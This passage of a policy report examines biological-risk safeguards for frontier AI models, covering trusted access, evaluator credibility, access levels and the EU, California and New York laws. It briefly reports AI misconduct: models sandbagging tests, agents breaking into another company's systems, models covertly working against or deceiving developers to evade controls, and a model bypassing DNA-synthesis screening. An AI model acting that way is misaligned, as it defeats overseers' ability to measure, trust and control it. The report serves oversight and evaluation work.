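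Access limited to vetted users has grown quickly. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still classed identity checks as experimental or proposed. OpenAI now has a tier that gives vetted organisations access to its main models for biological work. Applicants must supply details of their organisation and what they plan to do, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The company also sells GPT‑Rosalind, a life sciences model, only to approved organisations. It opened that programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

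Tiered access can also apply to other tools and to data. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose tiers for specialised biological tools and argue that managed access also provides a basis for overseeing how people use them. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that she wants tiers for the datasets most open to misuse, so that restrictions don't hold back legitimate scientists.

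The main weakness of trusted access is that vetting can confirm where someone works but not what they intend. Vetting is good at keeping out novices, who mostly don't belong to a research institution. It is less reliable against the trained biologist in the expert threat model, who may have excellent credentials and would also get the most help from looser restrictions. Vetting can also be unfair to legitimate scientists, because independent researchers and small laboratories may find it harder than large universities to supply the required evidence.

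### GovAI's proposal for a common standard

GovAI addresses many of these problems in seven recommendations, grouped under four principles.

| Principle | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Companies' results should be comparable | 1. Report performance on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, with the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts. 2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do |
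| The deployment matters | 3. Report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment, not once per model |
| Safeguards have to change | 4. Specify how requirements become stricter as a model's potential help to attackers increases within a capability tier. 5. Report how the company reassesses and updates safeguards after new findings |
| Legitimate science needs protection | 6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable. 7. Add other oversight wherever the company relaxes the model's restrictions |

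The first recommendation would have made Meta's 98% much easier to interpret. It would also expose gaps like the one BioTIER found, if the shared benchmark covered the relevant subject. Some of the benchmark's questions would have to stay private, as in capability benchmarks.

#### Why one verdict per model isn't enough

A developer may offer the same model through a chatbot, a service for software companies and a trusted access programme. Even if the filters on Anthropic's Fable were adequate for the public, a reader could not infer that the safeguards on Mythos were adequate, because Mythos relies more on choosing its users carefully.

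Tools make the differences larger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents (models that use software to carry out tasks) can already choose and operate several specialised biological tools at a basic level. A model connected to such tools may do things that neither could do alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore recommends testing the agent and its tools together, including whether people can interrupt an action that goes wrong.

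Test results can also go out of date within weeks. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models a few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.8 was stable, but GPT-5.5's rate of correct refusals had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Over the same period, Google's external filter had gone from producing none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals to producing almost all of them. By July, a model report published at launch would have been wrong about the safeguards of three of the four models. GovAI's fifth recommendation would at least require developers to explain how they keep their assessments up to date.

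#### Why requirements should rise with capability

A safeguard that lets through 5% of dangerous requests leaves more risk if the model behind it gives better help. Suppose that a successful request raises an attacker's chance of making a weapon by 1 percentage point with an older model and by 10 with a newer one. To keep the added risk the same, the newer model's safeguards could let through only 0.5%. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well, but safeguards clearly need to let less through as models give better help.

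Capability thresholds are too coarse to ensure that safeguards strengthen as models become more capable, since models as different as Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 fall between the same two thresholds. A company could keep the same safeguards through several generations of models without breaking a rule tied only to those thresholds. Anthropic does vary its protections for models between the two thresholds, but GovAI wants companies to specify how the requirements will increase, which would let outsiders check whether a company had followed its own plan. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that Anthropic's policy no longer even names the test results that would show a model had crossed a threshold.

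#### Safeguard levels

GovAI also sketches how evaluators could combine results from all the layers into composite "safeguard levels". A level would describe a whole deployment, including its access controls and monitoring, and help people judge whether the deployment was adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker. GovAI calls the framework preliminary, and the report has not been formally peer reviewed.

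It makes more sense to rate a deployment separately against each type of attacker than to combine the results for its safeguards into a single grade. An average could let excellent filters make up for monitoring that barely exists. Grading by the weakest layer would be too harsh on a trusted access programme, which deliberately relaxes its filters and relies on vetting and oversight instead. A public chatbot might deserve a high rating against novices and a lower one against experts who can make a dangerous task look routine. A trusted access programme might keep out almost all novices but depend on monitoring to catch a malicious insider. Evaluators could support the novice rating by testing the filters and the application process. To rate protection against insiders, they would need records of how the monitoring had performed on real accounts, which only the company has.

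## What makes an evaluator credible

An outside evaluator usually depends on the developer for the model, the time to test it and the records of how its safeguards have performed, so readers need a way to tell a thorough, independent assessment from one that the developer has shaped. They first need to know what the developer asked the evaluator to do.

### Three reasons to bring in an outsider

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an evaluator can confirm the developer's own work, test the model by other methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Each of these jobs requires different access.

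An evaluator can check a developer's work by rerunning its tests, which requires a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. It can also review the design of the tests from documents alone. For example, a biologist might notice that a set of questions about pathogens measures general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. With the developer's risk analysis and decision rules, an evaluator can also review the whole argument from the test results to the release decision, as METR did with part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. An evaluator who sees only documents can find bad reasoning but can't tell whether staff made mistakes while running the tests.

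An evaluator that tests a model with its own methods needs less paperwork and more time with the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work in which outside teams do this. For GPT-5, this work included testing whether the model could plan laboratory work. To measure what a model can do, the evaluator ideally has a version with little safety training. To attack the safeguards, it needs the version that customers will use and a list of known weaknesses, so that it doesn't waste time rediscovering them.

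An expert who helps a developer write a threat model or design a test needs close contact with its staff, and may not need access to the model. This help can greatly improve the developer's testing, but it doesn't give the public an independent check, because the expert is in effect part of the developer's team. When a model report mentions work with outside biosecurity experts, readers should find out whether those experts advised the developer or evaluated the model independently.

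### Six criteria

People often use "independent" to cover everything they want from an evaluator. This section separates six criteria because an evaluator can meet five and fail the sixth.

| Criterion | What it means | How an evaluator could fail on this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Access | It has the right versions of the model, with enough information and time | An excellent team gets four days with a model that refuses most of its questions |
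| Independence | It doesn't stand to gain or lose from the result | It hopes that the developer will hire it again |
| Control over method and conclusions | It chooses the tests and decides what the results mean | An unpaid expert runs only the tests that the developer picked |
| Expertise | It understands both biology and how to get the most out of a model | Good virologists use weak prompts and underestimate the model |
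| Security | It can protect the model and any dangerous findings | Someone steals its notes on a working jailbreak |
| Freedom to publish | It can tell the public what it found, including bad news | Its contract lets the developer block the report |

Some of these criteria can conflict. An evaluator with deeper access has more secrets to protect, so the developer will want tighter security and more control over what the evaluator publishes. Expertise can also conflict with independence. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that people with the right knowledge will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

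### AEF-1 and SecureBio's rules

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose members include SecureBio, published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. SecureBio, which helped to write it, groups the requirements under five headings: enough access and resources, few conflicts of interest, freedom to decide on the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

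AEF-1 requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristic they are studying. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues' *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it also recommends sharing system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model), information about training, and the developer's earlier results and known weaknesses where relevant. It treats at least 20 business days as often necessary. Evaluators that adopt AEF-1 answer a list of questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest, so readers can see where an assessment fell short.

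None of the five headings covers expertise. A team could apparently satisfy all of them without employing a biologist, so readers still have to check who did the work.

Under its own rules, SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, and for another without filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it must say so in its public report.

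SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs for some assessments and accepts no money for others. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it discloses in its public reports whether it received funding. Developers see a report before publication, but they cannot remove findings for being unfavourable. If SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. This is useful because readers cannot otherwise tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the main result.

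SecureBio also guards against developers training models to pass its tests. It keeps some tasks completely private and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the tasks it has shared. If a model scored 70% on the shared tasks and 50% on equally hard private ones, the most likely explanation would be that the shared tasks had leaked into its training data. SecureBio gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't find out which questions a model got wrong and train it on those.

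These rules work only if SecureBio is willing to lose business over them. Little besides embarrassment would stop a less scrupulous evaluator from publishing the same rules and quietly ignoring them.

### SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. SecureBio had access from 2 to 9 April, at most six working days. OpenAI provided two snapshots of the unfinished model and switched off its external biology filters, but the snapshots still had the refusals learned in training.

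SecureBio ran its own written tests and computer-based tasks on the newer snapshot. Three of its scientists, who had 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also questioned both snapshots at length.

The written tests gave clear results because the model refused very few questions. It outscored every specialist who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test. The computer-based tasks were harder to interpret. On a series of protein design tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability.

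Some responses also began with a refusal but then offered a safer-sounding alternative that solved much of the original problem. Counting only the statements of refusal would have made the model look much safer than it was.

In conversation, the model tended to discuss ideas while withholding practical detail. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much the model helped novices, but that it might still help experienced people plan their research. Some refusals weakened when the scientists presented a request as harmless. SecureBio didn't systematically try to jailbreak the model, so it was unsure whether the safeguards would stop a determined user. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan sophisticated work was still a critical concern.

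The published rules refer to a later assessment, so SecureBio may not have written them in this form by April. The April assessment still meets them well on control and publication. SecureBio used its own tests and published findings unfavorable to OpenAI, along with its own doubts. The assessment does worse on access because OpenAI had removed only one layer of safeguards, and the remaining refusals spoiled part of the testing. SecureBio also had less than a third of the time described in AEF-1 as often necessary.

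Access was better for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. SecureBio received both the version OpenAI planned to launch and a "railfree" version, which has no filters and no trained refusals. One task concerned the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. The launch version refused the task outright. The railfree version usually found a way past one commercial screening program, though the method was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker. Without the railfree version, SecureBio would have learned only that the model refused.

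SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI had suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

The schedule was tighter for the next model, Astra. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with it, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit. SecureBio ended up with four days, according to its disclosure, which NPR reported.

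### How much access is enough

Other evaluators have also had little time to test models. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week and had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

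In a week, an evaluator can run the tests it already has, but it usually can't design new ones, adapt the old ones to an unfamiliar model, or find out why a test failed and run it again. A short assessment is therefore more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one that the model lacks. False alarms are still possible, because the evaluator may not have time to recheck a worrying result.

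Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels to describe what an evaluator receives. The levels combine access to the model, information about it, and time. Each level includes everything in the level below.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | It can send prompts and read the answers and the model's written reasoning, using versions without safety training or filters. It gets summary information about training and safeguards, and at least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious dangers or weaknesses |
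| AL2, "grey-box" | It can also train the model further, see the probabilities behind its answers and see how the filters respond. It gets a detailed account of the developer's test methods, and at least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of what the model can do, and where its safeguards are likely to fail |
| AL3, "white-box" | It can also examine and change the model's internal calculations and test the filters separately. It gets full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data, and more than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate of the model's highest ability, and whether the developer's reported results hold up |

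The probabilities in AL2 matter because an evaluator that only reads answers can easily miss rare ones. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator that asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). An evaluator that can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word can estimate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works best for short answers, since a model can phrase a long laboratory protocol in many ways.

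AL3 would also help evaluators detect sandbagging, which is when a model does badly on a test on purpose. The model's answers alone may not reveal this, but its internal calculations sometimes can.

SecureBio had less time than AL1 requires for its assessments of both GPT-5.5 and Astra. Charnock and colleagues still think developers can clearly provide AL2, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with those that remain. Companies have provided parts of it before. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, gave the American and British government institutes several versions of their filters, with details of how they worked and where they were weak. But when the proposal appeared in January 2026, no outside evaluator seemed to have tried white-box methods on a closed model, and no company seemed to have given an evaluator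 more than 20 business days.

### How much confidence an assessment supports

Good access doesn't guarantee a trustworthy conclusion, since the developer may have supplied misleading information or left something out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels run from AAL-1 to AAL-4, and at higher levels auditors rely less on the company's claims and examine more of the company.

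At AAL-1, about the best level that current practice offers, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. In biology, the auditor might conclude that one version of a model failed to help with certain laboratory tasks under stated conditions.

At AAL-2, the auditor sees more of the company's private information and looks at risks across the organization. The auditor might then be able to judge whether the company's whole process for deciding on biological safeguards is sound, including how the company protects model versions it never releases. Those versions matter because a thief or a malicious employee could use a model that has no filters.

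At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, such as a hidden set of worse test results. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so every current assessment relies partly on trusting the company, however good the evaluator is.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. That would suit biological safeguards, since some models' refusal rates have changed considerably within weeks. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits. But the proposal would impose new duties on those organisations, including disclosing their financial relationships and enforcing a waiting period before staff move between auditors and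 AI companies.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have reasons for caution. A rival could learn a lot from a model's training data or internal design. Even the probabilities in AL2 can reveal a model's size and structure to someone who analyses enough of them. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas between them.

An evaluator of biological risk can itself become a source of danger. It may hold a version of the model without refusals, or a list of prompts that defeat the filters, and either would be valuable to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show that they can handle sensitive access before they receive it, and to get only the minimum information they need. SecureBio is similarly cautious with its own tests and reserves the right to decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use are inadequate.

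Evaluations create practical problems for developers as well. Staff have to set up the access, answer questions and supervise the work. A long evaluation can delay a release, or end with results for an outdated version of the model. The Forum also notes that few organisations can do this work well and that their methods vary in quality, so a developer may spend weeks helping an evaluator and learn little.

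Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks. Evaluators can examine a model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can give evaluators temporary accounts, record everything they do, or have them read sensitive documents on site. A single liaison can reduce the load on other staff. Banks and drug companies use similar precautions when outsiders inspect them.

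Security seems a strong reason not to share weights or full training data, but a weak reason to limit assessments to four days. Letting an evaluator keep a model without refusals for three more weeks after the first adds some risk, but probably much less than granting access at all. The developer mainly loses time, which is a legitimate commercial concern in a race between companies but shouldn't be treated as a security concern.

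### Money and dependence

Evaluators complain that they can't do much about such limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses poor terms may lose its access, and readers would learn even less about the model.

Money adds to this dependence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and can easily come to depend on the companies whose products they evaluate. Rules like SecureBio's, under which payment can't depend on the result, prevent a developer from paying more for a favorable result, but the developer can still influence the evaluator more subtly by deciding whether to hire it again next year.

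Working for free doesn't fully remove an evaluator's conflicts of interest. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. METR has acknowledged that these benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. It has also disclosed that it shares a building with some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

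METR deserves credit for the disclosure, which lets readers discount the findings if they want to. Other arrangements have been less open. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators, with access much like an employee's. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate business arrangement. According to NPR, neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

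Conflicts like these will be hard to avoid while the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and new ways of paying auditors to make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Until such measures are in place, readers can at least check whether an evaluator has ever published something its client would have preferred to keep quiet, as both SecureBio and METR have.

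### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements offering four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) much deeper access than SecureBio had. Depending on the work, they can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

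| Evaluator | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss after the main training, and how it could improve them |
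| Goodfire | Models during training, to help OpenAI find and fix problems |

As ITPro describes them, none of the four agreements covers biology. They mostly concern alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends. A perfectly aligned model could still help a bioterrorist who convinced it he was a vaccine researcher. Apollo and METR may learn something useful about OpenAI's monitoring in general, but they would need different tests to find out whether that monitoring catches biological misuse.

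OpenAI has so far announced its deepest access for work on alignment, while its best-known biological evaluator had four business days with its flagship model. The emphasis on alignment is understandable after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. But OpenAI also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which lists biosecurity among the areas companies should monitor. It described the agreements as a first phase, so a biological evaluator could still join.

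The agreements also have different purposes. Transluce will largely check and improve OpenAI's own methods. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to supplying expertise, although OpenAI says Goodfire will publish its findings too.

### Three imaginary evaluators

The table uses the six criteria to compare three hypothetical evaluators of a closed model, one that customers can use but not download.

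| Criterion | Paid by the developer, free to publish | Government institute that publishes nothing | Unpaid academic with public access only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Potentially deep, and before release | Potentially deepest, including classified tests | Only after release, with the safeguards on |
| Independence | Weakened by the hope of more work | No commercial tie, but open to political pressure | Strong |
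| Control | Strong if the contract guarantees it | Strong within the agreement | Complete, within what any customer can do |
| Expertise | Depends on its staff | Probably strong, with secret knowledge of weapons | Perhaps excellent, but narrow |
| Security | Set by contract | Probably strong | Not needed for access, but needed for dangerous findings |
| Freedom to publish | Yes | None in practice | Yes, with some legal risk |

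Suppose all three conclude that the model can't help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The public can learn most from the paid evaluator because it is free to publish. Its report would show which versions it tested, how hard it tried and how it graded the answers, so a sceptical virologist could look for mistakes. That reduces the damage from its conflict of interest, but payment could still have affected choices that are hard to see in a report, such as stopping a test just before it produced an embarrassing result.

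A government institute that does not publish its evaluations may well have the best evidence. It could compare the model with secret information about real weapons programmes, and its findings could lead the developer to delay a release or the government to act. This makes it credible to officials and the developer, but nobody else can assess its findings. CAISSI has come closer to this position since it stopped publishing its evaluations. If a developer announces that such an institute tested its model and raised no objection, readers must rely on the developer's account of what the institute found.

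The academic's conclusion would be the weakest of the three, because an ordinary customer often can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer, or had its answer blocked by a filter. But if the academic did get the model to explain a dangerous step, that would be strong evidence that the safeguards had failed under the conditions an attacker would face, and another specialist could repeat the test. The academic might hesitate to try because a company could close the account or threaten legal action. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes calls for legal "safe harbors" to protect outside evaluators who work in good faith.

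The academic would do much better with an open-weight model. They could remove its refusals, train it further and study its internal calculations with no time limit. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. An academic with enough computing power could get most of the model access in AL3 without asking anyone, though not the developer's internal test results or training data. But the tests could begin only after the developer had released the weights and could no longer take them back.

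## What mandatory regimes require

The evaluators described so far could test an unreleased model only if its developer agreed. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that take some of these decisions away from developers. People tend to call all of these laws mandatory, but a law can impose any of four quite different duties:

- **To publish.** The developer tells the public something, such as its safety framework or a summary of its biological tests.
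- **To report to an authority.** The developer gives information to a government body, which may keep it secret.
- **To accept an outside check.** Someone from outside the company tests the model or audits the company's procedures.
- **To withhold an unsafe model.** The developer must not release a model, or must withdraw it, if the risk is too high.

A law can impose one of these duties without the others. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. If the law required only publication, the developer could publish the result and release the model with no safeguards. The public might never hear about it if the law required only a report to an authority.

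An outside reviewer may also audit the company's procedures rather than test the model, as under the White House Accord. An auditor might approve a company that followed its own rules even if those rules were weak.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the limit as having systemic risk.

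Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to bring out harmful behaviour. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and hacking, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before the duties took effect comply.

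The article doesn't mention biology, but Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as lower barriers to developing weapons, among the systemic ones. A recital helps courts and officials interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. Still, a developer that ignored a risk listed in the preamble would struggle to argue that it had assessed systemic risks properly.

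The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their models have systemic risk. A company that plans to release the weights of a very capable model therefore has the same duty to test it as a company that keeps its weights private. The Act's rules for general-purpose models cover only models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, so a specialised biological model, such as one that only predicts protein structures, would probably fall outside them, however useful it was to a weapon-maker.

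### The Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves developers to work out what a state-of-the-art biological evaluation involves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of the detail in its safety and security chapter.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every developer of a model with systemic risk has to comply with Article 55. Signatories can use the Code to show how they comply, while other developers must show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Meta therefore doesn't have to follow the Code's procedures, but it still has to evaluate its models.

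Signatories of the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents enabled by a model; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first category covers models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers or significantly increase the damage they could do, so it includes helping novices copy a known weapon as well as helping expert teams develop a more harmful one.

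A signatory first describes how the harm could occur. It then tests the model, estimates the risk and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. The testers have to elicit the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, so a signatory can't report a low score after making little effort. The criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so that a signatory that complies still has a threshold ahead as its models improve.

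The Code also requires a company to reduce any risk that isn't acceptable under the company's criteria before it goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. The company may have to restrict or withdraw a model that is already on sale. But the company writes the criteria, so the effect of these requirements depends largely on whether the AI Office is willing to challenge lenient criteria.

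#### What the AI Office receives

Each signatory writes a safety and security model report for the AI Office. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, how much margin for error it has left, and what conditions would invalidate its reasoning. The company also describes the evaluations, elicitation and scoring, compares the scores with human baselines where that makes sense, and includes at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant evaluation.

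This is close to what developers would publish under the STREAM standard. The AI Office should therefore receive the example questions and the conditions under which the conclusion would change, both of which were missing from the three public reports of 2025.

The AI Office receives the full report by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. It may accept the report up to 15 business days late if the company has supplied an interim version and the Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The company doesn't need to wait for approval before release, so officials might find a serious flaw in a biological test only after millions of people have started using the model.

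The public gets much less information, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive or commercial details.

Signatories must report serious incidents within a fixed time of learning that their model was involved. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (such as the theft of a model's weights), 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

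#### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Article 55 doesn't require an outside evaluator, but the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. Evaluators for biological risk need expertise in biology and adequate security.

Under one of two exceptions, a signatory can do without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that has already been through the full process. This makes sense for a smaller version of an existing model, which is unlikely to contain more virology knowledge than the original. The exception would be harder to defend for a new flagship model.

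A signatory can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones and couldn't appoint any. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call lasting 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can do this work in biology, so the exception could matter a good deal. In either case, the company must justify the absence of outside evaluators in its report to the AI Office.

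After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. An academic who would otherwise test a closed model as an ordinary customer could learn far more with this access.

### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information. If those aren't enough to tell whether a developer has complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model for these evaluations, including its source code.

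If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict sales of a model or have the developer withdraw or recall it. A recall would work well for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose fines for intentional or negligent breaches, including refusing to give it access to a model. When setting the amount, it considers the developer's commitments under the Code.

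By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months. A case that begins with a document request and includes a model evaluation could easily take longer, so an absence of fines at this stage would be weak evidence that developers were complying.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). This threshold is ten times the EU's. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

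The law covers "catastrophic risk", which for biology means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will give expert-level help with creating or releasing a weapon and so contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition excludes information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

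That exclusion fits the distinction evaluators make between textbook knowledge and practical help. A model that recites a published protocol probably creates no catastrophic risk in the legal sense, but one that works out why a particular attempt failed might. Cases between these two are harder to classify. For example, a model could combine scattered facts from 30 public papers into one clear plan, and lawyers could argue over whether that plan was already public in a similar form.

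A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it assesses them, the safeguards it applies and its use of third parties to assess risks. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It can include this information in an ordinary model report.

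These rules do not require a biological test. A developer has to explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and the definition of catastrophe includes biological weapons, so a framework that ignored them would be hard to defend. But the developer chooses the tests, thresholds and safeguards, and it could truthfully report that no third party was involved.

The law makes the company's own promises enforceable. If a company's framework says it won't release a model above a certain biological threshold without particular filters, releasing the model without them breaks the law. The company can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. On its face, this allows a company to weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker rule and publish the change a few weeks later.

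#### What California's officials learn

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The incident reports and summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will see only anonymised incident totals in annual reports, which begin in January 2027.

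The definition of an incident leaves out many events that a biosecurity official would want to know about. Under its first part, a developer would have to report the theft of weights for a model that could help make a pathogen only if the theft led to death or injury. If police arrested a user before he finished making a weapon with a model's help, there might be nothing to report, because the harm hadn't happened. One part of the definition covers a kind of near miss, but it concerns models that deceive their developers to get around controls, not people who misuse models.

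A California State Assembly bill analysis shows that legislators deliberately narrowed the bill in this way. Late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. Legislators also removed a requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2030, which appears in an earlier draft in CalMatters' bill history, *SB 53* (2025).

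The final maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of a year's revenue. The penalty also applies only to large developers. A smaller company with a frontier model has to publish basic facts about it and report incidents, but it wouldn't face this penalty for failing to do so.

Officials may also find it hard to detect a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does give whistleblowers substantial support. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for employees who handle these risks and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee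 who suffers retaliation can sue. An employee who knew the company had skipped a promised biological test could therefore tell the attorney general with some protection.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that replaced the original article with one much closer to California's law and dropped the prohibition.

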